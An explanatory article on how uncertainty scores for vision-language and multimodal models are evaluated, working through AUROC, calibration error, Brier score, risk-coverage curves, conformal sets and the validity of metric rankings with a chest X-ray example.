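# Reliability of uncertainty metrics for multimodal models in real-world deployment

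## What uncertainty scores and uncertainty metrics measure

Multimodal models are AI systems that answer questions about images, video or audio as well as text. Those that handle only images and text are called vision-language models. Their wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as their right ones, so users cannot tell them apart by tone. Researchers have therefore developed uncertainty scores, which should be high when an answer is likely to be wrong, and they use uncertainty metrics to evaluate those scores. Some metrics have been recommended because they rank the same models in a similar order across datasets. This consistency has been shown only on benchmarks, so someone who wants to rely on a model elsewhere also needs to know what the metric measures and whether it is relevant to their decision.

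When a hospital uses a vision-language model to read chest X-rays and the model returns "pneumonia", the hospital must either accept the answer or send the scan to a radiologist. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) proposes that human doctors should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. To follow this rule, the hospital needs a confidence score for the scan and a threshold below which a radiologist reads it.

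An uncertainty score is a number for one answer, such as a model's reading of a scan, and the hospital has it when deciding what to do. An uncertainty metric is calculated over a test set and cannot be calculated for a single patient. Evaluators run the model on many scans whose correct readings are known, collect the scores, and measure how well they separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

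Papers do not always distinguish uncertainty scores from uncertainty metrics. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) uses "uncertainty metric" for the number it computes on a single question, then evaluates that number with measures that are also called metrics. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, makes finer distinctions. It explains that uncertainty has no ground truth, so researchers evaluate a score against a target that does, usually the correctness of the answer. They then need a criterion for correctness, such as an exact text match, the judgment of a second model, or the judgment of a human reader. Applying this criterion to an answer produces its correctness label, and every metric below depends on that label.

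### Where the scores come from

The simplest score is stated confidence, a percentage that the model adds to its answer when asked. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) also tests a cruder variant, in which the model is prompted to return "unknown" if it cannot answer confidently.

A second method, P(true), puts the model's own answer back into a prompt and has the model label it (A) true or (B) false. The uncertainty score is one minus the probability the model gives to "true" rather than "false".

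Other scores use the probabilities behind the original answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy of that step is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

which is near zero when one token takes almost all the probability and large when many tokens compete. An alternative is −log p of the token the model in fact wrote. Either way there is one number per token, and the user must boil them down to one per answer, by taking the mean or the maximum.

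Semantic entropy works with meanings instead of words. The user puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness switched on, and groups the answers by what they mean. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, so "pneumonia in the left lung" and "left-sided pneumonia" count as one. With p(C) as the share of group C,

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C).

If seven of ten sampled answers indicate pneumonia, two indicate fluid around the lung and one indicates a normal scan, the entropy is about 0.80 (using natural logarithms). If all ten agree, it is zero. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times also gets a zero, so a zero doesn't show that the answer is correct. Lau and colleagues' score also measures the spread of sampled answers, and they do not aim to detect such repeated errors.

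| Score | Needs token probabilities? | Model runs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 1 |
| P(true) | Yes | 2 |
| Token entropy or likelihood | Yes | 1, or 2 with a separate run for the score |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Optional | 11 |

The choice of score often depends on whether the user can access the model's probabilities. Makers of closed models tend to withhold them. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found only two commercial vision-language models that exposed the probabilities needed for its comparison. P(true) and token entropy require these probabilities, but users can still estimate semantic entropy by counting how many samples fall in each group.

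### Ten scans, three metrics

Suppose the hospital tests its model on ten scans that radiologists have already read. The table lists the model's answers from most to least confident. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the hospital accepts that answer and every answer above it, and sends the rest to a radiologist.

| Scan | Confidence | Answer | Answered share | Error rate among accepted answers |
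|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.75 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.65 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.50 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

The model is right six times out of ten. Let the uncertainty score u be one minus the confidence.

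AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(u of wrong > u of right) + ½ P(u of wrong = u of right).

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The wrong answers on scans 9 and 10 have higher uncertainty than all six right answers, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. Scan 7 adds five and scan 2 adds one, for a total of 18. The AUROC is therefore 18/24, or 0.75, where 0.5 is what random guessing would give and 1 is perfect. Five of the six misordered pairs come from scan 2, where the model was wrong but had low uncertainty. If a more lenient judge had accepted that answer, the AUROC would have been 20/21, or 0.95, with no change to the model or its uncertainty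 scores.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at the values of the scores and not just at their order. A model is well calibrated if, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 turn out correct. To estimate the departure from this ideal, one sorts the n answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

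ECE = Σ (answers in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

With five bins of width 0.2, each including its upper edge, scans 1 to 3 fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.90 and their accuracy is 0.67, so the gap of 0.23, weighted by the bin's 0.3 share of the scans, contributes 0.070 to the ECE. Scans 4 to 7 contribute 0.010, scans 8 and 9 contribute 0.005, and scan 10 contributes 0.030, for a total ECE of 0.115. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same answers give an ECE of 0.285. Small samples therefore call for caution, and ECE tends to be too high in them.

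The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − c)².

Scan 1 contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and scan 2 contributes 0.90² = 0.81. The average over all ten scans is 0.199, where lower is better.

If the model instead reported 60% confidence on every scan, all ten answers would fall in one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.60. The ECE would be zero, which is better than the model's original score. But the confidences would not help the hospital choose which scans to send to the radiologist, and the AUROC would drop to 0.5. Halving each of the model's original confidences would have the opposite effect. The order of the scans, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but the confidences would no longer match how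 often the model is correct.

| Confidence shown | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE, five bins (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model stated it | 0.75 | 0.115 | 0.199 |
| 0.60 on every scan | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
| Half the stated value | 0.75 | 0.283 | 0.270 |

Assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy, can give a low calibration error without helping to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Liang and colleagues note this problem in their survey. Seifi and colleagues report results for a constant prediction next to their calibration results so that readers can see whether a score does any better. Seifi and colleagues consider the Brier score more informative than calibration error because it also penalises uninformative predictions.

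ECE and the Brier score require numbers between 0 and 1 that can be read as probabilities. An entropy of 0.80 is not a probability, so entropy scores must be converted first. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) rescales all scores to between 0 and 1 before computing ECE, while Seifi and colleagues use labelled examples to learn the error rate that corresponds to each score. In both cases, the ECE reflects both the score and the conversion. AUROC does not change under any conversion that preserves the order of the scores.

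### How much work the model can take over

A hospital will probably care less about any of these than about the last two columns of the table of ten scans. They describe selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the others. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) sets out the standard formal picture: a predictor produces the answer, and a gate releases it or holds it back according to a threshold t. For an uncertainty score u,

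answered share(t) = number of cases with u ≤ t / number of all cases,

risk(t) = number of wrong answers with u ≤ t / number of cases with u ≤ t.

Papers on selective prediction call the answered share "coverage". Loosening the threshold traces a curve of risk against answered share, and the table shows ten points on it.

The curve shows both the risk at a given answered share and the largest answered share at a given risk. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for retinal disease, reports the first at an answered share of 90% and the second at a risk of 5%. For the ten chest scans, the risk is 33%, and the largest answered share is only 10% because the second most confident answer is wrong. With a risk limit of 20%, the hospital could automate six scans, or seven if the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) applies the same measures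 to questions about video with sound, at risk limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

These figures slightly overstate the system's performance because they use the threshold that works best in hindsight. A hospital has to fix its threshold before patients arrive, so Seifi and colleagues add a measure in which they choose one threshold on a small calibration sample and apply it unchanged to every benchmark.

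To summarise the whole curve, researchers take the area under it, known as AURC, which here is roughly the average of the last column, 0.27. The area depends on how often the model is right as well as on how good its scores are. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of vision-language models, therefore relies mainly on the prediction rejection ratio, which places the area between that of a random order and that of a perfect one:

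PRR = (AURC − AURC of random order) / (AURC of perfect order − AURC of random order).

For the ten scans this is (0.27 − 0.40) / (0.11 − 0.40), or about 0.45. A value of 0 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they do as well as possible. Risk can change sharply at the start of the curve, as it does at scan 2, where it rises from 0% to 50%. To reduce these jumps, *The Cost of Reasoning* also reports a version of risk that divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of cases. With this version, scan 2 raises the risk only to 10%.

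### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with an uncertainty score. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the basic procedure for a model that assigns a probability to each option in a fixed list.

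1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, say 10%, and set aside n labelled cases that the model has not seen in training.
2. For each of these cases compute a score s = 1 − (probability of the correct option). It is large when the model is badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 500 cases that is the 451st smallest.
4. For a new case, return every option whose own score, 1 − (probability of that option), is at most q.

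If q is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives pneumonia 0.70, fluid 0.20, a collapsed lung 0.06 and no finding 0.04 for a scan, the set contains pneumonia and fluid. If it gives pneumonia 0.96, the set contains only pneumonia.

A conformal prediction set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the quality of the model, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones. This probability is called set coverage, but papers also use "coverage" for the answered share, which is a different quantity. The guarantee can fail when the data change. Even when it holds, it is an average over all cases, and Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple procedure tends to give coverage below the target on hard subgroups and above it on easy ones.

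A guarantee that holds for any model cannot by itself distinguish a good model from a bad one. Random scores satisfy it too, with sets so large as to be useless. What varies is the size, and so Azad and colleagues take as their main metric the average over N test cases,

mean set size = (1/N) Σ (number of options in the set).

Smaller prediction sets are better, as long as they still contain the correct answer often enough (coverage), which is checked separately. Set size measures how uncertain the model is overall, not whether its wrong answers had higher uncertainty scores than its right ones, which is what AUROC measures.

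### What images add

Nearly all of these scores and metrics come from work on classifiers and text-only language models. Images introduce new problems. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three kinds using VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. The image may be blurred, poorly lit or obstructed. The question may be vague. Or both may be clear, but the image lacks the evidence needed to answer the question.

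The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the patient moved and blurred the scan, the hospital should repeat it, and a radiologist may read the blurred scan no better than the model does. If the request form is ambiguous, someone should reword it. If the scan cuts off the base of the lung, even an expert can't use it to find fluid there. A single uncertainty score can be high in all three cases, so the hospital can't tell from the score alone which problem it has.

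Images and text can also contradict each other. For example, a referral may mention a fracture that the image does not show. The model might rely on the referral instead of the image and write "fracture" with a high token probability. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) treats potential conflict of this sort as the biggest challenge in the area. To test whether a score depends on the image at all, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping the answer fixed, corrupting or removing the image, and recomputing the score. If the score does not change, it probably depends on the text alone.

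Answer length also affects what these scores measure. The benchmarks that Seifi and colleagues use range from multiple choice, where the reply is one option number, to descriptions of several sentences. For a single option number, the token probabilities are close to a direct measure of which option the model favours. In a paragraph, the mean may obscure the probability of "fracture" by averaging it with those of dozens of words like "the" and "shows". P(true) gives one score for many claims. The correctness label also covers the whole answer, so one false claim can make an otherwise sound report count as wrong. The basic conformal procedure needs a list of options to choose from, which a free-text report doesn't provide.

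### Ranking models and ranking scoring methods

When researchers say that a metric produces a stable ranking, they may mean a ranking of models or of scoring methods. Azad and colleagues rank models. They apply the same procedure for building conformal sets to 18 vision-language models on six datasets and compare the mean set sizes. Seifi and colleagues mainly rank scoring methods. They run stated confidence, P(true), token entropy, semantic entropy and several related methods on the same 12 models to see which gives the best AUROC or the largest share of questions answered.

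A stable ranking of models does not imply a stable ranking of scoring methods, or vice versa. Two scoring methods applied to the same stored answers share the same correctness labels, so any difference in the metric comes from the scores. The three rows of sticker, stated and halved confidence above are compared in this way, and which row is best depends on whether ECE or AUROC is used. Two models give different answers and differ in accuracy. A metric that varies with accuracy, such as risk at a given answered share, may therefore put the models in the same order everywhere simply because the same models are more accurate everywhere. The hospital can use a ranking of models to decide which system to buy and a ranking of scoring methods to decide which number to print under the word "pneumonia".

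## Why consistent rankings do not prove that a metric is valid

Suppose the hospital wants to buy one of four models and compares them on three sets of chest scans. If a metric ranks a different model first each time, and the hospital can find no reason for the change, the metric doesn't help it choose. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found this problem when they tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another, so someone who chose it for its rank on the first would have had poor results on the kind of question in the second.

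This is the best case for consistency, and measurement theory, which grew out of psychological testing, makes it exact. A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. Random error in either of two measurements weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the outcome).

If a metric has a reliability of 0.25, its correlation with any outcome the hospital cares about cannot exceed 0.5, even if the idea behind the metric is sound.

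A metric should rank models in the same order across different kinds of images only where their true order stays the same. If one model is better on X-rays and another on photographs of skin, a good metric should rank them differently on the two, and a metric that never changed its order would miss that difference.

### Kendall's tau and Kendall's W

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same n models. A pair of models is concordant if both rankings put the same one ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

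τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. If one set of scans ranks four models P, Q, R, S and another ranks them Q, P, R, S, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs of models, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Kendall's W handles any number of rankings at once. Add up each model's ranks over m datasets to get R_i, and let R̄ = m(n + 1)/2 be the average of these sums. Then

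W = 12 Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)).

If the third set of scans gives P, Q, S, R, the rank sums are 4 for P, 5 for Q, 11 for S and 10 for R, and W is 0.82. Identical rankings would give a W of 1. Random rankings give an average of 1/m rather than 0, where m is the number of datasets. That average is 0.50 for two datasets, 0.33 for three and 0.05 for twenty, so a W of 0.4 is only slightly above chance with three datasets but far above it with twenty.

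### Reliable but not valid

A metric can give the same result every time and still not measure what its users think it measures. For example, a judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent, but its choices would not depend on the quality of the answers. Norman and colleagues had each judge compare pairs of answers several times and swapped the order of the answers. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but they also had position biases of 0.192 and 0.125, on a scale where 0 means no preference for either position and 0.5 means that the judge always picks the same one.

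In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models simulated predictions and asked them to describe each with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "likely" or "highly uncertain". The models mostly chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they often chose a stronger phrase for a smaller number. They did worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood. Giving the models the exact summary statistics did not solve the problem.

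Several reliable metrics can also disagree with one another. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares methods for making a model's creative writing more varied, using six metrics of diversity and novelty. Each metric gave nearly the same results on separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of at least 0.969, but the metrics agreed only moderately with one another. By the formula above, so little noise would barely lower the correlations between metrics, so the metrics must measure somewhat different things, and their consistency doesn't show which of the six a user should trust.

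### What counts as evidence of validity

A hospital can calculate how well a model's uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones on scans with known readings. But it wants to know whether the scores will do so for next year's patients, which it cannot observe yet. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the thing of interest. There are several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

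Content validity is the extent to which a test covers what it is meant to assess. A test of uncertainty scores for chest scans should include blurred images, vague requests and scans that cut off the relevant part of the lung, if the hospital will encounter all of these. A test with only clean images may rank the models very consistently on those images. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce a score while leaving out part of what it should cover.

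Convergent validity requires different measures of the same thing to agree, so consistent rankings are some evidence of it. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) treats unstable rankings across tests of the same ability as a sign of low convergent validity. In one example, models that rank at the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism fall almost to the bottom when they have to complete passages on the same subject. If a metric ranked models the same way despite such a change of format, that would be much stronger evidence of validity than consistent rankings across two multiple-choice datasets.

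Discriminant validity requires measures of different things to give different results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The correct answer to many BBQ questions is "not answerable", which a model can miss because of poor reasoning as well as bias. For an uncertainty metric, the obvious comparison is with accuracy, because the metric may add no information if the two always give the same ranking.

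The hospital most needs predictive validity, which means that a metric's current values forecast a later outcome, such as how many wrong readings get past the threshold in the next six months. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) classes this as criterion validity, along with agreement between a score and an outside standard measured at the same time. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of leaderboards for AI agents, calls reliability necessary but insufficient and recommends checks against an external criterion.

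Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

A ranking can repeat across datasets for at least three reasons even if the metric is not valid. The metric may track a stable property other than uncertainty, such as accuracy. All the models may also get worse together, or all the datasets may share a bias.

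### The metric may follow accuracy

The previous section described a version of risk that divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, including those the system passes to a person. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, average this risk over all answered shares. They call the result AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk coverage curve, and show that for answers that are simply right or wrong

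AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²,

where acc is accuracy and lower is better. The last term is what would remain if the scores separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The term before it is the extra cost of putting some wrong answers ahead of right ones. For the ten scans of the previous section, with an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.75, the two terms are 0.06 and 0.08, and the AUGRC is 0.14.

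Now compare a model A that is usually right with a model B that makes more errors but gives better warning of them.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Cost of imperfect ordering | Cost that remains with perfect ordering | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.077 |

Model A ranks higher, which is the right result for total risk. Averaged over all thresholds, A lets through about 41 wrong answers per 1,000 scans and B about 77. If a wrong reading gets through, the patient is not helped by the fact that the model usually flags its errors. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to reward a model both for making fewer errors and for catching more of the errors it makes.

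AUGRC ranks A above B, which is wrong as a measure of self-knowledge, meaning how well a model's uncertainty scores flag its own errors. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, B gives the wrong one the higher uncertainty score 85% of the time, while A does so only 60% of the time, not far above guessing. B would rank below A even with perfect uncertainty scores, because its AUGRC would then be 0.045, compared with A's 0.041 (lower is better).

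The same thing can happen on every dataset. In the following example, model A is always more accurate, but sometimes A has the better uncertainty scores and sometimes the other model does.

| Dataset | Accuracy, A and B | AUROC, A and B | AUGRC, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.60 and 0.85 | 0.041 and 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.88 and 0.72 | 0.80 and 0.65 | 0.028 and 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.92 and 0.68 | 0.55 and 0.80 | 0.036 and 0.095 |

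AUGRC ranks A first on all three datasets, so its Kendall's W is 1. AUROC's ranking changes on the second dataset. Choosing a metric by consistency would therefore favor AUGRC, but that consistency doesn't show which model gives better warnings.

The Brier score has a similar problem. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% gets 0.21. Neither model's confidence helps identify its errors, but the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score. *Safetywashing* (2024), which examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability, found that Brier scores closely track capability. Root-mean-square calibration error, a relative of ECE, had a correlation of only about 20% with capability on the knowledge test MMLU.

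The hidden quantity could also be model size. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that standard statistical methods for extracting "capabilities" from many benchmark scores often recover little more than each model's size.

A metric that ranks models in the same order as accuracy is not necessarily bad, because more accurate models may also have better uncertainty scores. To find out whether they do, an evaluator has to look at a metric such as AUROC separately or compare models of similar accuracy. Comparing the stability of the metrics' rankings will not answer the question. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods of scoring the confidence of image classifiers, using both AUGRC and the older AURC. Each metric gave stable rankings across resampled test data, but the top three methods changed between the metrics on five of the six datasets.

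In one case, the method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC. A few confident errors near the start of the risk curve outweighed hundreds of other errors, and those few were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Resampling would not change this ranking, because it comes from the way AURC weights errors.

### All the models may fail together

Kendall's tau and W use only ranks, so both stay at 1 if every model gets worse but their order doesn't change. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of at most 5% among the answers it does not send to a radiologist, and then buys a new scanner. With the new scanner, every model's error rate could rise above 5% while tau and W stay at 1.

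| Model | Error rate among accepted answers, old scanner | Error rate among accepted answers, new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 12% |
| Q | 3% | 15% |
| R | 4% | 21% |
| S | 5% | 30% |

All four models met the limit before and none does now, yet their ranking has not changed. The ranking still correctly shows that P is the best of the four, but the hospital needs the error rates to tell whether any of them is good enough.

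A ranking may not reveal that every candidate is weaker than it seems, as the judges that Norman and colleagues tested show. On one widely used benchmark, the judges agreed with human verdicts between 79% and 85% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest so that 1 is perfect, was only between 0.38 and 0.51. For every judge, this was at least 33 percentage points below the raw agreement.

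### All the datasets may share a bias

One might hope to deal with a flawed dataset by adding more datasets. Kearns makes this case for benchmarks of mathematical reasoning: individual benchmarks have problems, but many measurements together should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers. That works for errors that differ from dataset to dataset. If

measured value = true value + shared bias + random error,

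then averaging over m independent datasets divides the variance of the random error by m and leaves the shared bias untouched. With enough datasets, the evaluator gets a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If the bias favours one model over another by more than their true difference, every dataset will repeat the same wrong order.

Desai and colleagues found signs of shared method effects in real benchmarks. They tried to predict how closely two benchmarks' rankings would agree from whether the benchmarks tested the same concept and whether they used the same score format. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and shared concept no longer predicted greater agreement. A multiple-choice test of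 whether models refuse harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-text tests of refusal.

These correlations show that agreement between datasets can come from how researchers score the answers, but they do not show that the judge-scored rankings are wrong. Scoring can affect an uncertainty metric in this way because the metric depends on correctness labels, and a judge that wrongly accepts one model's style of answer will do so on every dataset it labels.

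To check whether a consistent ranking comes from the evaluation method, researchers can vary that method. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing several psychological traits with the same set of methods, then checking whether results agree more when they share a trait or when they share a method. For a multimodal model, this could mean asking the same questions in multiple-choice and free-text form, and having both radiologists and a language model judge the answers. A ranking that stayed the same across those changes would be harder to explain as a product of the format or the judge.

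### The Refusal Index

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stability of a metric's results as evidence that the metric is valid, and does so more carefully than most papers. It proposes the Refusal Index, which measures whether a model refuses the questions it would get wrong, and tests it on 16 models with text-only questions from five datasets. The index is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model will refuse a question and the probability that it will get the question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals and errors are unrelated.

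A single run shows only whether the model refused, and not how likely it was to do so. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the index in two passes:

1. Ask all the questions and let the model refuse. Record its refusals, and whether each answer it gives is right.
2. Ask the refused questions again with a prompt that demands an answer, and record whether those answers are right.
3. Sort the questions into four groups: refused and wrong, refused and right, answered and wrong, answered and right.
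4. Assume that a hidden tendency to refuse and a hidden tendency to err lie behind these outcomes, and that their joint distribution has the dependence of a two-dimensional normal distribution. Find the correlation ρ that makes the four counts most likely.
5. Convert it to a rank correlation: Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it had to answer them all. If refusals had nothing to do with errors, the model would get about 250 of the refused questions wrong. If it would instead get 333 of them wrong, then ρ is 0.5 and the Refusal Index is 0.48. The model has still refused 167 questions that it could have answered correctly, and answered 167 wrongly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the best models in the study reached 0.52.

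Pan and colleagues tested the metrics' stability with four prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. For the five models they highlight, the standard deviation of the refusal rate across prompts was on average 39% of its mean. The equivalent figure was 9% for the Refusal Index and between 19% and 47% for three simpler metrics that combine accuracy and refusals. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with 23% for the Refusal Index. This is good evidence that telling a model to be more careful does not change the index much. That is useful because a hospital, for example, would not want a model to look better at recognising its errors just because someone had made it refuse more often.

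They then calculated W over eight settings: the four prompts on SimpleQA and four hallucination benchmarks, which test whether models make up answers or contradict the text they are given. To check whether a metric's ranking was stable only because accuracy or refusal rates were, they fitted the part of each metric that rises or falls steadily with those rates, subtracted it, and ranked the models on the remainder.

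| Metric | W | W without the effect of accuracy | W without the effect of refusal rate | W without either effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right among attempted answers | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| F-score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Weighted score | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Refusal Index | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, initially has the most consistent ranking. It loses most of that consistency when the effect of accuracy is removed. The Refusal Index has a much less consistent ranking at first, but the most consistent one after the adjustment. Removing the effect of accuracy is the right kind of test for the problem with AUGRC, and it shows why the metric with the highest W need not be the best one.

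Pan and colleagues infer from these results that the index captures "a stable, intrinsic aspect of model knowledge calibration". The evidence for stability across datasets is weaker than this suggests. They give 0.25 as the value of W for random rankings, which is correct for four settings but should be 0.125 for eight, so it is unclear how far 0.47 is above chance. Four of the eight settings also use the same questions, so some agreement among them is expected.

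The paper's Refusal Index values for five models on the four hallucination benchmarks give a W of only about 0.21, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance. Llama-3.1-70B has the highest value when the supplied text supports a false claim and the lowest when the supplied documents contradict each other, while Mistral-Large has the lowest in the first case and the highest in the second. Five models are too few to rule out real agreement, but these figures give no evidence of a trait on which models keep the same order across different kinds of task. The average value also falls from 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia to 0.24 with contradictory documents.

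The index's partial independence from accuracy and refusal rate is discriminant evidence for calling it "intrinsic", because it makes two alternative explanations less likely. However, accuracy still accounts for about 24% of the variation in the index between models (an absolute correlation of about 0.5). Pan and colleagues find that the developer's model family predicts the index better than size or accuracy does. This could reflect a real difference in how well models identify questions they can't answer. It could also reflect a difference in how models respond to instructions about refusing, since both passes depend on such instructions. A tendency of this sort could be stable and largely unrelated to accuracy.

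The Refusal Index has an 85% correlation with an AUROC that Pan and colleagues compute by asking each question 100 times and counting refusals. This supports using their two-pass method in place of repeated sampling, which needs far more queries. But both measures use the same model's refusals on SimpleQA, so their agreement cannot show that those refusals are informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

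The index has not been checked against an independent outcome. One could measure it on SimpleQA, then give the same models questions from real users, require each model to answer a fixed share of them, and have experts count the wrong answers. If the index predicted those counts better than accuracy alone, that would be a reason to use it when choosing a model. For a multimodal model, the new questions would have to include images, because a model that declines obscure factual questions when it should may still answer confidently about a scan too blurred to read.

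## How sample size affects metrics and rankings

A metric calculated on a test set estimates its value on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Small test sets can cause both variance and bias in this estimate. Variance, the scatter between samples, makes the ranking of models change from sample to sample, so a user can see it in a low Kendall's W. Bias does not average out and can put the models in the same wrong order every time, as can bias that datasets share.

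ECE estimates from small samples can vary widely. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a language model's ECE under several limits on reasoning length, with 40 to 50 usable answers per setting. ECE was 0.044 with no reasoning and 0.050 with a medium amount, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 0.049 across runs, so the data don't show which setting has the lower ECE. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) recalculated ECE on random subsets of a 771-question test, with 100 subsets at each of five sizes from 50 to 500 questions. The values varied much more among the small subsets. The design exaggerates this difference somewhat, because random subsets of 500 from the same 771 questions share most of their questions.

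### Why ECE is positive for a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a model reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. In a bin of ten answers, the accuracy matches the confidence only if exactly seven are right, which happens in 27% of samples. Every other result leaves a gap. ECE uses the absolute size of the gap, so a bin with too many right answers cannot cancel one with too few. For a calibrated bin with n answers and true accuracy p,

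expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)).

The gap shrinks as n grows and is smaller when p is close to 1. The table gives exact values for two perfectly calibrated models and an overconfident one.

| Answers per bin | Reports 70%, right 70% | Reports 95%, right 95% | Reports 98%, right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
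| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

With ten answers per bin, the overconfident model gets the best ECE of the three. On a test set of 1,000 answers in 100 bins of ten, the difference between the overconfident model's ECE and the 70% model's is more than five times the standard deviation of that difference. Almost every test set of this size would therefore rank the overconfident model above the 70% model, even though the 70% model is perfectly calibrated.

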